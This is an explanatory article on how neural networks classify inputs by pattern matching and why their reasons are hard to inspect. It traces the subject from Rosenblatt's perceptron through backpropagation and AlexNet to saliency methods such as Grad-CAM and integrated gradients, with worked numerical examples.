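# How Neural Networks Classify by Matching Patterns, and Why Their Reasons Are Hard to Inspect

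## How the first learning machines matched inputs to stored patterns, 1957 to 1969

A neural network is a system of many simple connected units that learns from examples to sort inputs into categories. The input may be a photograph, a recording or a piece of text, and the category may be a letter of the alphabet, a disease or the next word of a sentence. The network computes how well the input matches patterns it learned during training and outputs the category with the best match. No programmer writes these patterns. They exist only as numbers, billions of them in large present-day networks, and a person who reads the numbers usually cannot tell what they represent. As a result, a network can be right nearly all the time without anyone, including its builders, being able to explain why it gives the answers it does.

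The learning machines of the late 1950s and 1960s already classified inputs by matching them to stored patterns, and their arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt first described the best known of them, the perceptron, in 1957.

### Scoring an input against a template

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. For example, a drawing on a grid of three rows and three columns becomes nine numbers, read row by row, with 1 for a lit cell and 0 for a dark one. An X, which lights the four corners and the centre, becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). A plus sign, which lights the centre row and the centre column, becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

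A neuron is one unit of the network. It has a weight for each number that it receives, and this weight fixes how strongly, and in which direction, that number affects the neuron. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. Mathematicians call the result the dot product of the two lists:

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

The neuron then passes on a number called its activation. In the simplest neurons, the activation is the sum itself. Others apply a further step to the sum, such as outputting 1 if it reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

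If one neuron has the nine numbers of the X as its weights, and a second neuron has the nine numbers of the plus, each list of weights works as a template, a stored pattern against which the dot product scores the input. Because every number here is 0 or 1, the score is the number of lit cells that the drawing shares with the template. An X with one corner missing scores 4 against the X template and 1 against the plus template, because the X and the plus share only the centre cell.

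Present-day networks convert such scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For the damaged X this gives

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7) ≈ 0.95

as the probability of an X. The outputs of softmax are positive and add up to 1, but that alone does not make 0.95 a measured rate of success. With two classes the formula depends only on the difference between the scores, here 3. Doubling all the weights would double the difference and lift the probability to 0.998, although the drawing would fit the templates no better than before.

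| Drawing | Score as X | Score as plus | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete X | 5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| X with one corner missing | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| X shifted one cell to the right | 0 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Complete plus | 1 | 5 | 0.02 |

The third row shows the method's main weakness. When the X moves one cell to the right, its right-hand corners fall off the grid, leaving only the middle cells of the top row, the right-hand column and the bottom row lit. All three belong to the plus template and not to the X template. The machine therefore misreads the drawing as a plus, and gives this wrong answer the same 0.95 it gave its correct answer about the damaged X. The small grid exaggerates the problem because the shift cuts off part of the figure, but even on a larger grid a thin stroke that moves sideways can miss its template completely.

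### The perceptron

A person chose the two templates above, but Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would find its own weights through training, which means making repeated small changes to them in response to examples. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a network with three kinds of units. Sensory units form an artificial retina and switch on where light falls. Each association unit adds up signals from sensory units scattered at random over the retina, some of which raise the sum while others lower it, and becomes active if the sum reaches a threshold. The association units send signals to response units, which give the machine's answer. Learning does not change the connections from the retina to the association units, only how strongly each association unit acts on the response.

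Rosenblatt meant the perceptron as a model of the brain, and he contrasted it with theories in which the brain stores coded images and recognises a thing by comparing it with them. In his model, memory need not contain any images. An experience leaves a changed preference for one response over another, held jointly by many units. He concluded that removing some of the association units would have little effect on any one discrimination but would slightly weaken everything the machine had learned. This is an early form of the difficulty people now have with neural networks, because a memory spread across many units cannot be looked up in one place.

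Four years later Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, set out the error-correction rule. The trainer shows the machine a labelled example, meaning an input together with its correct class. If the response is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, every active connection shifts by the same amount in the direction of the correct response. The 3 by 3 grid can do without association units, so that the weights attach directly to the cells. Let y be +1 for an X and −1 for a plus, and let the machine answer "X" when w · x is positive and "plus" when it is negative. After each error, the rule is

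w ← w + yx

Suppose that all nine weights start at zero. The X comes first and scores 0, which counts as an error because it is not positive, so the rule adds the X to the weights. The plus comes next. It scores 1, thanks to the shared centre cell, and the machine wrongly classes it as an X, so the rule subtracts the plus. The weights, laid out on the grid, are now

```
 1  -1   1
-1   0  -1
 1  -1   1
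```

With these weights the X scores 4 and the plus scores −4, and training stops. The centre cell now has a weight of zero, because it is lit in both figures and cannot help separate them. The damaged X scores 3 and the shifted X scores −3, the same margins as with the two hand-made templates.

Nothing has gone into these weights except examples that the machine got wrong. This holds however long the training lasts, provided that the weights start at zero. If cᵢ is the number of times the machine got example i wrong, then

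w = c₁y₁x₁ + c₂y₂x₂ + … + cₙyₙxₙ

and the score of a new input x is

w · x = c₁y₁(x₁ · x) + c₂y₂(x₂ · x) + … + cₙyₙ(xₙ · x)

Each dot product xᵢ · x measures how much the new input overlaps with an old example. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to examples the machine once got wrong, positive for one class and negative for the other. An example the machine never got wrong has a count of zero and does not affect the score.

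Rosenblatt derived an equation of the same form for the full machine. The signal that a stimulus sends to the response unit is a sum over all earlier stimuli. Each term multiplies the total reinforcement given for one earlier stimulus by a "generalization coefficient", the proportion of association units that respond to both that stimulus and the present one. This fits a little awkwardly with his rejection of stored images four years earlier. Although a perceptron stores no images and makes no one-by-one comparisons, its score is exactly what it would get by comparing the input with each of its past errors and adding up the results. It is harder to say whether anything similar holds for deep networks, whose weights are learned in a more complicated way.

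Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights classifies all the training examples correctly, and every example keeps coming back, the error-correction rule finds such a setting after a finite number of changes, whatever the starting point. His proof also gives an upper limit on the number of changes, though he called it a poor estimate of how many the machine would need. It is essential to change the weights only after errors, because a trainer who reinforces the correct class after every example, including those the machine already gets right, may ruin a good solution. Rosenblatt described a case in which one stimulus appears ten times as often as another and pushes the shared weights so far that the machine gets the rarer one wrong.

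But the guarantee covers only the training examples. A simple perceptron treats two stimuli as similar if they cover what Rosenblatt called "coincident areas". He conceded in his 1962 book that the simplest machines cannot apply a response learned for a square on the left of the retina to a square on the right that touches none of the same points. The remedy is to train on figures in many positions. Rosenblatt calculated in 1958 that a perceptron trained on enough squares and circles all over the retina would do as well on new ones as on old ones, provided that members of each class share more active association units with each other than with members of the other class.

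On the small grid this remedy works too, at a price. Add the shifted X to the training examples, with the label "X", and present the three drawings in rotation until the errors stop. The machine gets the X wrong once, the plus three times and the shifted X four times, and it ends with these weights:

```
 1   1   1
-3  -2   1
 1   1   1
```

The machine now classifies all three drawings correctly, scoring 2 for the X, −2 for the plus and 3 for the shifted X. Yet hardly anyone would recognise an X or a plus in this pattern, or guess from it what the machine is for. The machine also has not learned to handle shifts in general. An X moved one cell to the left scores −1, so the machine still classifies it as a plus.

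### Keeping the examples, and describing them better

A perceptron combines its examples into one set of weights. The nearest-neighbour method, which the statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced in 1951, keeps every example. To classify a new input, it finds the closest stored example and copies its label. On the grid, distance can be the number of cells in which two drawings differ. The shifted X differs from the plus in two cells and from the X in eight, so this method also misclassifies it. Storing one correctly labelled shifted X fixes the error immediately and leaves the other stored examples unchanged. Each decision is also easy to explain, because a person can look at the example whose label the method copied.

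The nearest-neighbour rule is crude, but it has a surprisingly good guarantee. In most real problems, even the best possible classifier makes some errors because the same input can belong to more than one class. For example, a hurried pen stroke may be a 1 from one writer and a 7 from another. Cover and Hart (1967) proved in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* that, with two classes, the rule's error rate approaches a limit of at most 2R\*(1 − R\*) as the number of stored examples grows without limit, where R\* is the error rate of the best possible classifier. This bound is never more than twice R\*.

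Davenport and Romberg (2017) give a short derivation of the nearest-neighbour rule's error rate in their lecture notes. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is almost identical to the new input, so its label is like a second draw with the same odds. Suppose inputs of a certain kind belong to class A nine times in ten. The best rule always answers A and errs 10 percent of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when the new input and its neighbour have different labels, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent.

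The condition of unlimited data matters because, with a finite collection, the closest example may be far away, and the result then depends heavily on how the machine measures distance. Counting cells is a bad measure for figures that change position, as the shifted X shows. A designer with limited examples therefore does better to have the machine compare more informative features of a drawing than its separate cells.

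In *Pandemonium*, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge (1959) proposed a machine built from many small units that work in parallel. He argued that nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact. He called the units demons and arranged them on four levels. Data demons at the bottom store the input and pass it on. Computational demons each calculate something about the input; in the version usually taught, they detect features such as a long vertical stroke or a curve. At the third level, one cognitive demon for each class weighs these results and produces a number, which Selfridge called a shriek. The decision demon at the top selects the class with the highest number.

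This is template matching on features, which are patterns that one stage detects and the next stage can use, whereas the simple grid machine matched single cells. The letters R and P share an upright stroke and a curve, so the scheme predicts that an R with a faint slanting leg should most often be mistaken for a P. Experiments in which people read hard-to-see letters found confusions largely of this kind. A system of this type by W. Doyle, with more than 30 feature analysers, learned from several hundred hand-printed letters and then identified nearly 90 percent of letters in unfamiliar sizes and styles. Critics objected that the old problem recurs with features, because an H turned on its side has two horizontal strokes and one vertical one, and would seem to need its own cognitive demon. When an engineer chooses what the computational demons detect, anybody can ask the engineer what each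 one means, but this is no longer possible once a network learns its own features.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

By the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed a mathematical theory of what perceptrons can do. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they treated perceptrons as the simplest learning machines and hoped that studying them would give more general insight into parallel computation. Their central idea was to limit how many points of the input each association unit can receive, and then ask which properties of a picture the machine can still detect by adding up weighted evidence. The order of a problem is the largest number of points that any one unit needs.

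The smallest hard case has two cells. The machine should give a positive score when exactly one of them is lit and a negative score when both are lit or both are dark. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂, and let b be a constant that the machine adds to every score. The four cases require

b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so no amount of training will help. The conditions conflict because a lit cell counts for the answer in one context and against it in another, while its weight always shifts the sum in the same direction.

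Minsky and Papert's parity theorem extends this to any number of cells. According to the university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, at least one unit must examine all n inputs at once to tell whether the number of lit cells is odd or even. Connectedness, or whether a drawing is all in one piece, poses a similar problem. An earlier text, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, contrasts it with an easier property. Small neighbourhoods are enough to establish that a picture consists only of lines, because it then has no interior points anywhere, but no small neighbourhood seems to provide evidence that the whole picture is connected.

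These theorems are consistent with Rosenblatt's 1962 proof that, for any classification of black-and-white pictures, there is a perceptron that can perform it. His construction gives each possible picture its own association unit, with a positive connection from every lit point and a negative one from every dark point, so that only an exact match activates it. Such a machine needs 512 units for the 3 by 3 grid and about 10¹²⁰ for a 20 by 20 grid. Rosenblatt called it uneconomical and of little practical interest. He had also reported in 1958 that his machines could learn to name a colour or a shape, but that commands involving relations, such as "Name the object left of the square", were generally too difficult for them in practice.

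The 1969 theorems apply to machines that add up evidence from restricted units in a single step, but many people took them to mean that neural networks in general could not learn complex patterns. A network whose intermediate units also learn their weights can easily solve the two-cell problem. In 1969 researchers still lacked an efficient way to train those units, although Rosenblatt had already given part of a chapter to what he called "back-propagating" error correction.

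### Three meanings of "why"

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and it too computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. To write a text, a program picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

Someone who asks why a network chose a particular class may want to know which parts of the input, which training examples, or which features inside the network mattered. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these as three kinds of attribution that developed in separate fields but use the same few techniques, such as making small changes and seeing how the output responds.

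All three questions have exact answers for the perceptron with two corrections. An X with one corner missing, for example, scores 3. In terms of the input, the three lit corners contribute 1 each and the lit centre contributes nothing. In terms of the training examples, the drawing shares four cells with the X, which counts once in favour, and one cell with the plus, which counts once against, giving 4 − 1 = 3. If the machine had association units, one could also list the active ones with their weights, which would add up to the same score. These answers are compatible because each divides the same total differently.

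In the perceptron with eight corrections, the shifted X scores 3, all from the three lit cells. The dark cell at the left of the middle row adds nothing to the score. But if that cell were lit, its weight of −3 would bring the score down to 0, and the machine would no longer classify the pattern as an X. Whether the cell's darkness is part of the reason for the decision depends on whether "reason" means what added to the score or what would have changed it.

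An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computed. Many explanations sound right but don't do this. Asked why the first perceptron calls a plus a plus, most people would point to the two bars that cross in the middle. That is a sensible description of a plus, but it is false of this machine, which gives the centre cell a weight of zero. Darkening the centre therefore leaves the score at −4. Removing something to see whether the output changes is called ablation. With only nine weights, nobody needs this test, because the zero is easy to see. In a network with millions of weights, there is no such zero to look for when checking the explanation about crossing bars.

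## Hidden layers learn their own patterns and become hard to read, 1986 to 2012

Adding a layer of neurons between the input and the output lets a network easily solve the two-cell problem that a perceptron cannot solve. This is called a hidden layer because neither the input nor the label specifies what its neurons should output. The hidden neurons' activations form a new description of the input, called a representation, and the output neuron matches its template against this representation instead of the original cells.

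### How a hidden layer changes what counts as similar

A network without hidden neurons gives similar answers to similar inputs, and similarity depends only on how much the inputs overlap. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) use this to explain why such a network fails on the two-cell problem, usually called exclusive-or. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ in both positions, yet both need the answer 1. The input (1, 1) differs from each of them in only one position but needs the answer 0.

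Suppose two hidden neurons each add up the values of the two cells. One outputs 1 if the sum reaches 0.5, so it detects that at least one cell is lit (OR). The other outputs 1 if the sum reaches 1.5, so it detects that both are lit (AND).

| Input | OR | AND | Score with template (1, −1) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
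| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) were as far apart as two inputs can be on this grid. They now have the same representation, (1, 0), so a single template can pick them out.

The thresholds are essential. If the hidden neurons just passed on their sums, the output would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which always equals some single weighted sum of the cells, and the impossibility proof would apply again. A hidden layer helps only if its neurons are nonlinear, meaning their output is not proportional to their input.

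Minsky and Papert already knew that a large enough hidden layer can recode the inputs so that the network can give any required set of answers. But researchers lacked a good way to find the weights.

### Backpropagation

The perceptron's learning rule requires the correct output for each neuron, which is unknown for hidden neurons. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, avoided the problem by calculating how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently found variants of the method.

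The calculation doesn't work with a hard threshold, because a slight change in a weight usually changes nothing and occasionally flips the output completely. The authors therefore used a smooth step. If s is a neuron's weighted sum, including a constant, its activation is

a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The slope of this curve at any point is a(1 − a).

In a simple example, one hidden neuron feeds one output neuron through a weight of 2, and the correct output is 1. One round of training goes as follows.

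1. The forward pass computes the activations. Let the hidden neuron's sum be 1.39, which gives it an activation of 0.8. The output neuron receives 2 × 0.8 and adds its constant, −1.6. Its sum is 0 and its activation 0.5.
2. The error is half the squared difference between the actual and the correct output, ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.
3. The backward pass starts at the output. The difference, −0.5, times the slope, 0.5 × 0.5, gives −0.125. This is the rate at which the error changes with the output neuron's sum. Multiplying it by the 0.8 that arrived through the connection gives −0.1, the rate for the weight of 2.
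4. To reach the hidden neuron, multiply the −0.125 by the weight of 2 and then by the hidden neuron's own slope, 0.8 × 0.2. The result is −0.04. A weight from a lit cell gets this rate, and a weight from a dark cell gets zero.
5. Every weight moves against its rate by a step whose size the trainer chooses. With a step factor of 0.5, the weight of 2 becomes 2.05 and the weight from the lit cell grows by 0.02. If the constants stay fixed, the output rises from 0.50 to about 0.51.

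A hidden neuron that feeds several others adds up the error signals that come back from all of them. The same step is repeated for each layer below, down to the input. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the method remains practical in large networks.

Backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because the weights can settle where every small change makes the error worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. This seldom happened in practice. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times and got stuck twice. One successful network, which needed 558 passes through the four inputs, had a single hidden neuron that switched on only when both cells were dark. This works as well as detecting that both are lit, but most people wouldn't have designed it that way.

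Training also has to start from small random weights. If all the weights started out equal, hidden neurons with the same connections would receive the same corrections and remain identical. The random starting weights therefore help determine which pattern each neuron learns.

### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on family relationships and then examined what its hidden neurons had learned to encode. He used two family trees of the same shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. Together the trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin, aunt, Jennifer". Given a person and a relationship, the network must output the third term, or every correct answer if there are several (Colin has two aunts).

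The input has 24 neurons for the people and 12 for the relationships, and each group feeds its own 6 hidden neurons. These 12 hidden neurons feed a middle layer of 12, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output neurons, one for each person. Because each person has a separate input neuron, the inputs for any two people are equally dissimilar and don't show whether they belong to the same generation or country.

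Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, until it answered them all correctly. He then looked at the weights from the 24 people to their 6 hidden neurons. One neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. A third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the remaining neurons ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the other tree had very similar representations. As a result, what the network learned about one tree helped it with the other.

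None of the 6 neurons encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the 6 relationship neurons encoded the sex of the answer. The network had learned the features useful for answering this particular set of questions, which were not quite the ones a person would list when describing a family.

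Hinton tested the network on the 4 facts he had left out. In two runs that started from different random weights, it got all 4 right once and 3 right the other time. The test was small but demanding, because during training the first person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer and had appeared with other answers. Direct associations between inputs and outputs would therefore have favored those wrong answers.

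The network describes each person by a distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines this as a scheme in which each item is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in representing many items. In the paper's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar pattern of activity, the same weight changes also make the network more likely to output that gorillas like onions, without a separate rule. The drawback, as with Rosenblatt's perceptron, is that no single place in the network stores the fact about chimpanzees.

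### One template at every position

A hidden layer can also solve the problem of the shifted X. The designer connects each hidden neuron to only a small region of the drawing and gives all the neurons the same weights. The network then compares one small template with the drawing at every position, an operation called convolution.

The 3 by 3 template of the X fits in nine positions on a 5 by 5 grid. The left block shows its nine scores when the X is in the top left corner, and the right block shows them after the X moves one cell to the right.

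```
5 0 2      0 5 0
0 2 0      2 0 2
2 0 1      0 2 0
```

The score of 5 moves with the X. If the next layer takes only the highest score, it receives 5 in both cases. The plus template never scores more than 3 on either drawing, so the network answers "X" both times. Unlike the perceptron, this network needs no shifted examples, because it applies the same nine weights at every position.

In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues used this design to tell a block-shaped T from a block-shaped C, each made of five cells. They noted that Kunihiko Fukushima had used a similar procedure in 1980. During training, they added up the weight changes computed for each copy and applied the total to every copy. The design handles changes in position but not rotation, so they trained the network on each letter in four orientations.

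Different training runs produced different templates, so two networks could classify every letter alike for different reasons. One template had a positive centre and negative surroundings, and it responded to the free end of the T's stem, which has fewer neighbouring cells than either end of the C. In the most common solution, which is harder to guess, each hidden neuron was on by default and switched off if any part of the letter fell within its region. Because the C is more compact, it switched off 20 neurons while the T switched off 21, and the network used that difference to tell them apart.

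### AlexNet

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) applied convolution and backpropagation on a much larger scale. Their network, now known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It learned about 60 million weights from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The first layer compares patches of the photograph with 96 templates, each 11 pixels high and wide in three colours, and later layers detect patterns in the resulting scores.

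In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program could name five classes for each photograph and was wrong if none of them was correct. A variant of AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. On the test photographs from the 2010 contest, AlexNet's first choice was wrong 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.7 percent for a leading earlier method that used image features designed by people.

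Krizhevsky and colleagues also looked at which photographs the network represents similarly. For each of five test photographs, they recorded the activations of the last hidden layer and searched the training set for the photographs with the nearest activations. They measured nearness by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The search found other pictures of the same kind of thing, such as dogs and elephants in various poses, although their pixels generally did not match those of the test photographs.

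This is the nearest-neighbour method with a better measure of distance. Counting cells put the shifted X closer to a plus, but the distance between hidden representations leaves out much of what changes when an elephant turns around. The search is separate from AlexNet's own classification, which applies the network's weights without looking up old photographs. A small distance shows that the network treats two photographs as similar, but not in what respect. They might share an elephant, grey skin or a dusty background.

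### Why the weights are hard to read

Hinton could read some of the family-tree neurons because of two unusual conditions. Each of a neuron's 24 weights came from an input neuron that stood for a named person, and he had shrunk every weight by 0.2 percent after each change so that only useful weights stayed large. In most of their simulations with more hidden neurons than the task required, Rumelhart and colleagues found the neurons "not readily interpreted". AlexNet's neurons beyond the first layer receive their inputs from other neurons that nobody has named.

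Distributed representation makes a network even harder to read, because information about a photograph is spread across many neurons, and each neuron affects many decisions. Every neuron in AlexNet's last hidden layer has a weight to each of the 1,000 classes, so a neuron that helps to identify a leopard also affects the scores for teapots and lorries. Networks may even store more features than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that even people who set all the connections by hand may have only an "illusory" understanding of such a network, because its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences.

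Nonlinearity is a further difficulty, even in a tiny network. AlexNet's hidden neurons output their sum s if it is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(0, s). Two such neurons can solve exclusive-or, as in network A below. Lighting the first cell raises the output by 1 if the second cell is dark and lowers it by 1 if the second cell is lit, whereas in a perceptron a lit cell always adds the same amount to the score. The effect of a weight also depends on the input. Changing the weight of −2 to −3 lowers the output for (1, 1) from 0 to −1 but leaves the outputs for the other three inputs unchanged.

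| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron, h₁ | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10) |
| Second hidden neuron, h₂ | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) |
| Output | h₁ − 2h₂ | −0.2h₁ + 2h₂ |

Network B gives exactly the same output as network A for every input. It has the same two hidden neurons in the opposite order, with their weights rescaled. One neuron's incoming weights and constant are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight is divided by ten. The other's incoming weights and constant are halved and its outgoing weight is doubled. These changes cancel out. Someone who assumed the largest weights matter most would pick the −2 in network A but the tens in network B, so a single weight has no meaning by itself. Even a layer of 12 neurons can be ordered in about 479 million ways, all of which compute the same function.

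An analyst can undo this difficulty by multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing one, which gives 1 and −2 in both networks, whatever the order and scale. Networks that divide the work differently among their neurons are harder to deal with. Hinton noticed that shrinking the weights sometimes made two neurons learn nearly the same pattern, each at half strength, because two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight. An analyst who removed only one of the two neurons would underestimate how much the network depends on the pattern.

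### Two replies

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2018) argues that whether a linear model is easier to interpret than a deep network depends on which of three things "interpretable" means. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, as a perceptron does.

Transparency may mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. In that case a model's size matters more than its type, and a linear model with enough inputs is less transparent than a small neural network. Transparency may instead mean that each input and each weight has an intuitive meaning. Linear models often lose their advantage here, because they tend to need elaborate engineered inputs to match a deep network, which can work on raw ones. Or transparency may mean that people understand the training method. Lipton agrees that linear models are better in this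 sense, since their training provably converges to a unique solution.

Even a weight with a clear label can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its inputs also include old age and other risks. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people get vaccinated, and that vaccination halves the risk, from 20 to 10 percent for the old and from 2 to 1 percent for the young. Then 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, but only 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model without age as an input will give vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu.

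Lipton's argument shows that nobody should call a model interpretable merely because it is linear, but linear models and deep networks are still not equally interpretable. The vaccination weight is misleading about the world, yet it correctly describes what the linear model does with that input for every patient. In a deep network, the effect of an input on the model's output can vary from patient to patient.

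Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable in the ordinary scientific sense. They apply four standard philosophical accounts of explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts the density of breast tissue in mammograms into four grades. In tests, the network agreed with expert assessments 77 percent of the time.

In the oldest account, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. The pixel values, the weights, the layout of the network and the rule that the most probable class wins are enough to deduce the grade the network gives any mammogram. A statistical account can explain why the network is usually accurate by citing its training procedure and data. The other two accounts require causes or a mechanism, and the neurons and the signals between them provide both. Adding layers makes these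 explanations longer, but they are still explanations. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity can hinder understanding, which depends partly on the person, but does not prevent explanation.

Some philosophers object that an explanation nobody can understand is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but that people can have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do when they first give correct explanations. Erasmus and colleagues use the word "interpretation" only for turning an explanation into a more understandable one.

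Their distinction clears up a confusion, since nothing about the network's calculation is secret or missing. But it doesn't help a radiologist much. The deduction from millions of weights has the same form whether or not the network graded the mammogram correctly, and it doesn't identify the tissue that mattered. A radiologist would need the shorter account that interpretation is supposed to provide. Because a shorter account leaves things out, someone has to check that it still describes the network accurately.

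## Heat maps that show which parts of the input mattered, from 2013

The best-known kind of short explanation for a network's decision is a heat map laid over the input. Each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a text, gets a score for how much it contributed to the decision, and the map shows these scores as colours. Researchers call it an attribution map or a saliency map. It shows which parts of the input mattered, which is only the first of the three meanings of "why".

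A deep network's score, unlike a perceptron's, is not a sum with one term for each part of the input. To divide the score among the pixels, researchers have to choose a rule, and different rules can give different heat maps for the same network and photograph.

### Covering parts of the image, and the gradient

The most direct rule is to ablate parts of the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded, for each position, the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball".

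Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the object and not just guessing from the surroundings, though they showed only three photographs. The other two photographs show that a strongly active feature doesn't always decide the class. In a picture of a car, the most active feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel hurt the classification most. In a picture with several objects, the most active feature responded to faces, but the correct classification depended on the dog.

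Covering is slow, because the network has to run again for every position of the square. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, got a map from a single backward pass. They started from a template score, w · I + b, where I is the list of pixel values. Here the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no such template for all photographs, but close to one particular photograph I₀ its score for class c is approximately linear:

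S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The list w is the gradient, which contains the rate at which the score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. Backpropagation calculates such rates for the weights and can continue one step further, to the pixels. A colour pixel has three values, so the map shows the largest of the three rates, ignoring the sign.

To test the maps, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The boxes had an error rate of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winning entry. This was respectable for a network trained only on class labels, which don't show where objects are.

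The gradient measures how much the score would change if an input changed, which can differ from how much that input added to the score. For the perceptron with eight corrections, the gradient is −3 for the dark cell that added nothing to the score of the shifted X. Multiplying each gradient by its input value gives that input's contribution, which is 0 for the dark cell.

### Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look grainy. Guided backpropagation, a variant from 2014, makes them crisper by setting negative values to zero during the backward pass. But Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues pointed out in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that the maps from guided backpropagation hardly depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" looked almost the same as the map for "dog".

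Their own method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where neurons respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, but still correspond to places in the image. The layer consists of many grids of activations, one for each template. If A_k(i, j) is the activation of template k at position (i, j), the method computes

α_k = the average of ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j) over all positions

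map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

The number α_k measures how much template k favours class c. The map is the sum of the templates' activations, each multiplied by its α_k, without the negative totals, which probably belong to other classes. In AlexNet and VGG, another image network, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of about 16 by 16 pixels. This is fine enough to separate the cat from the dog, but not to show whether the network used the cat's stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied the map by the guided-backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

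On VGG, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had an error rate of 56.5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for gradient maps. This test scores a map on how well it marks the object, whether or not the network used the object. A network might recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and a map that correctly highlighted the leaf would then score worse.

### Integrated gradients

A simple network with one input and one hidden neuron exposes a weakness of the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered the function

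f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. A gradient map would therefore assign no importance to the only input, even though changing it from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input value has moved:

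IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. For a real network, a program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient 20 to 300 times.

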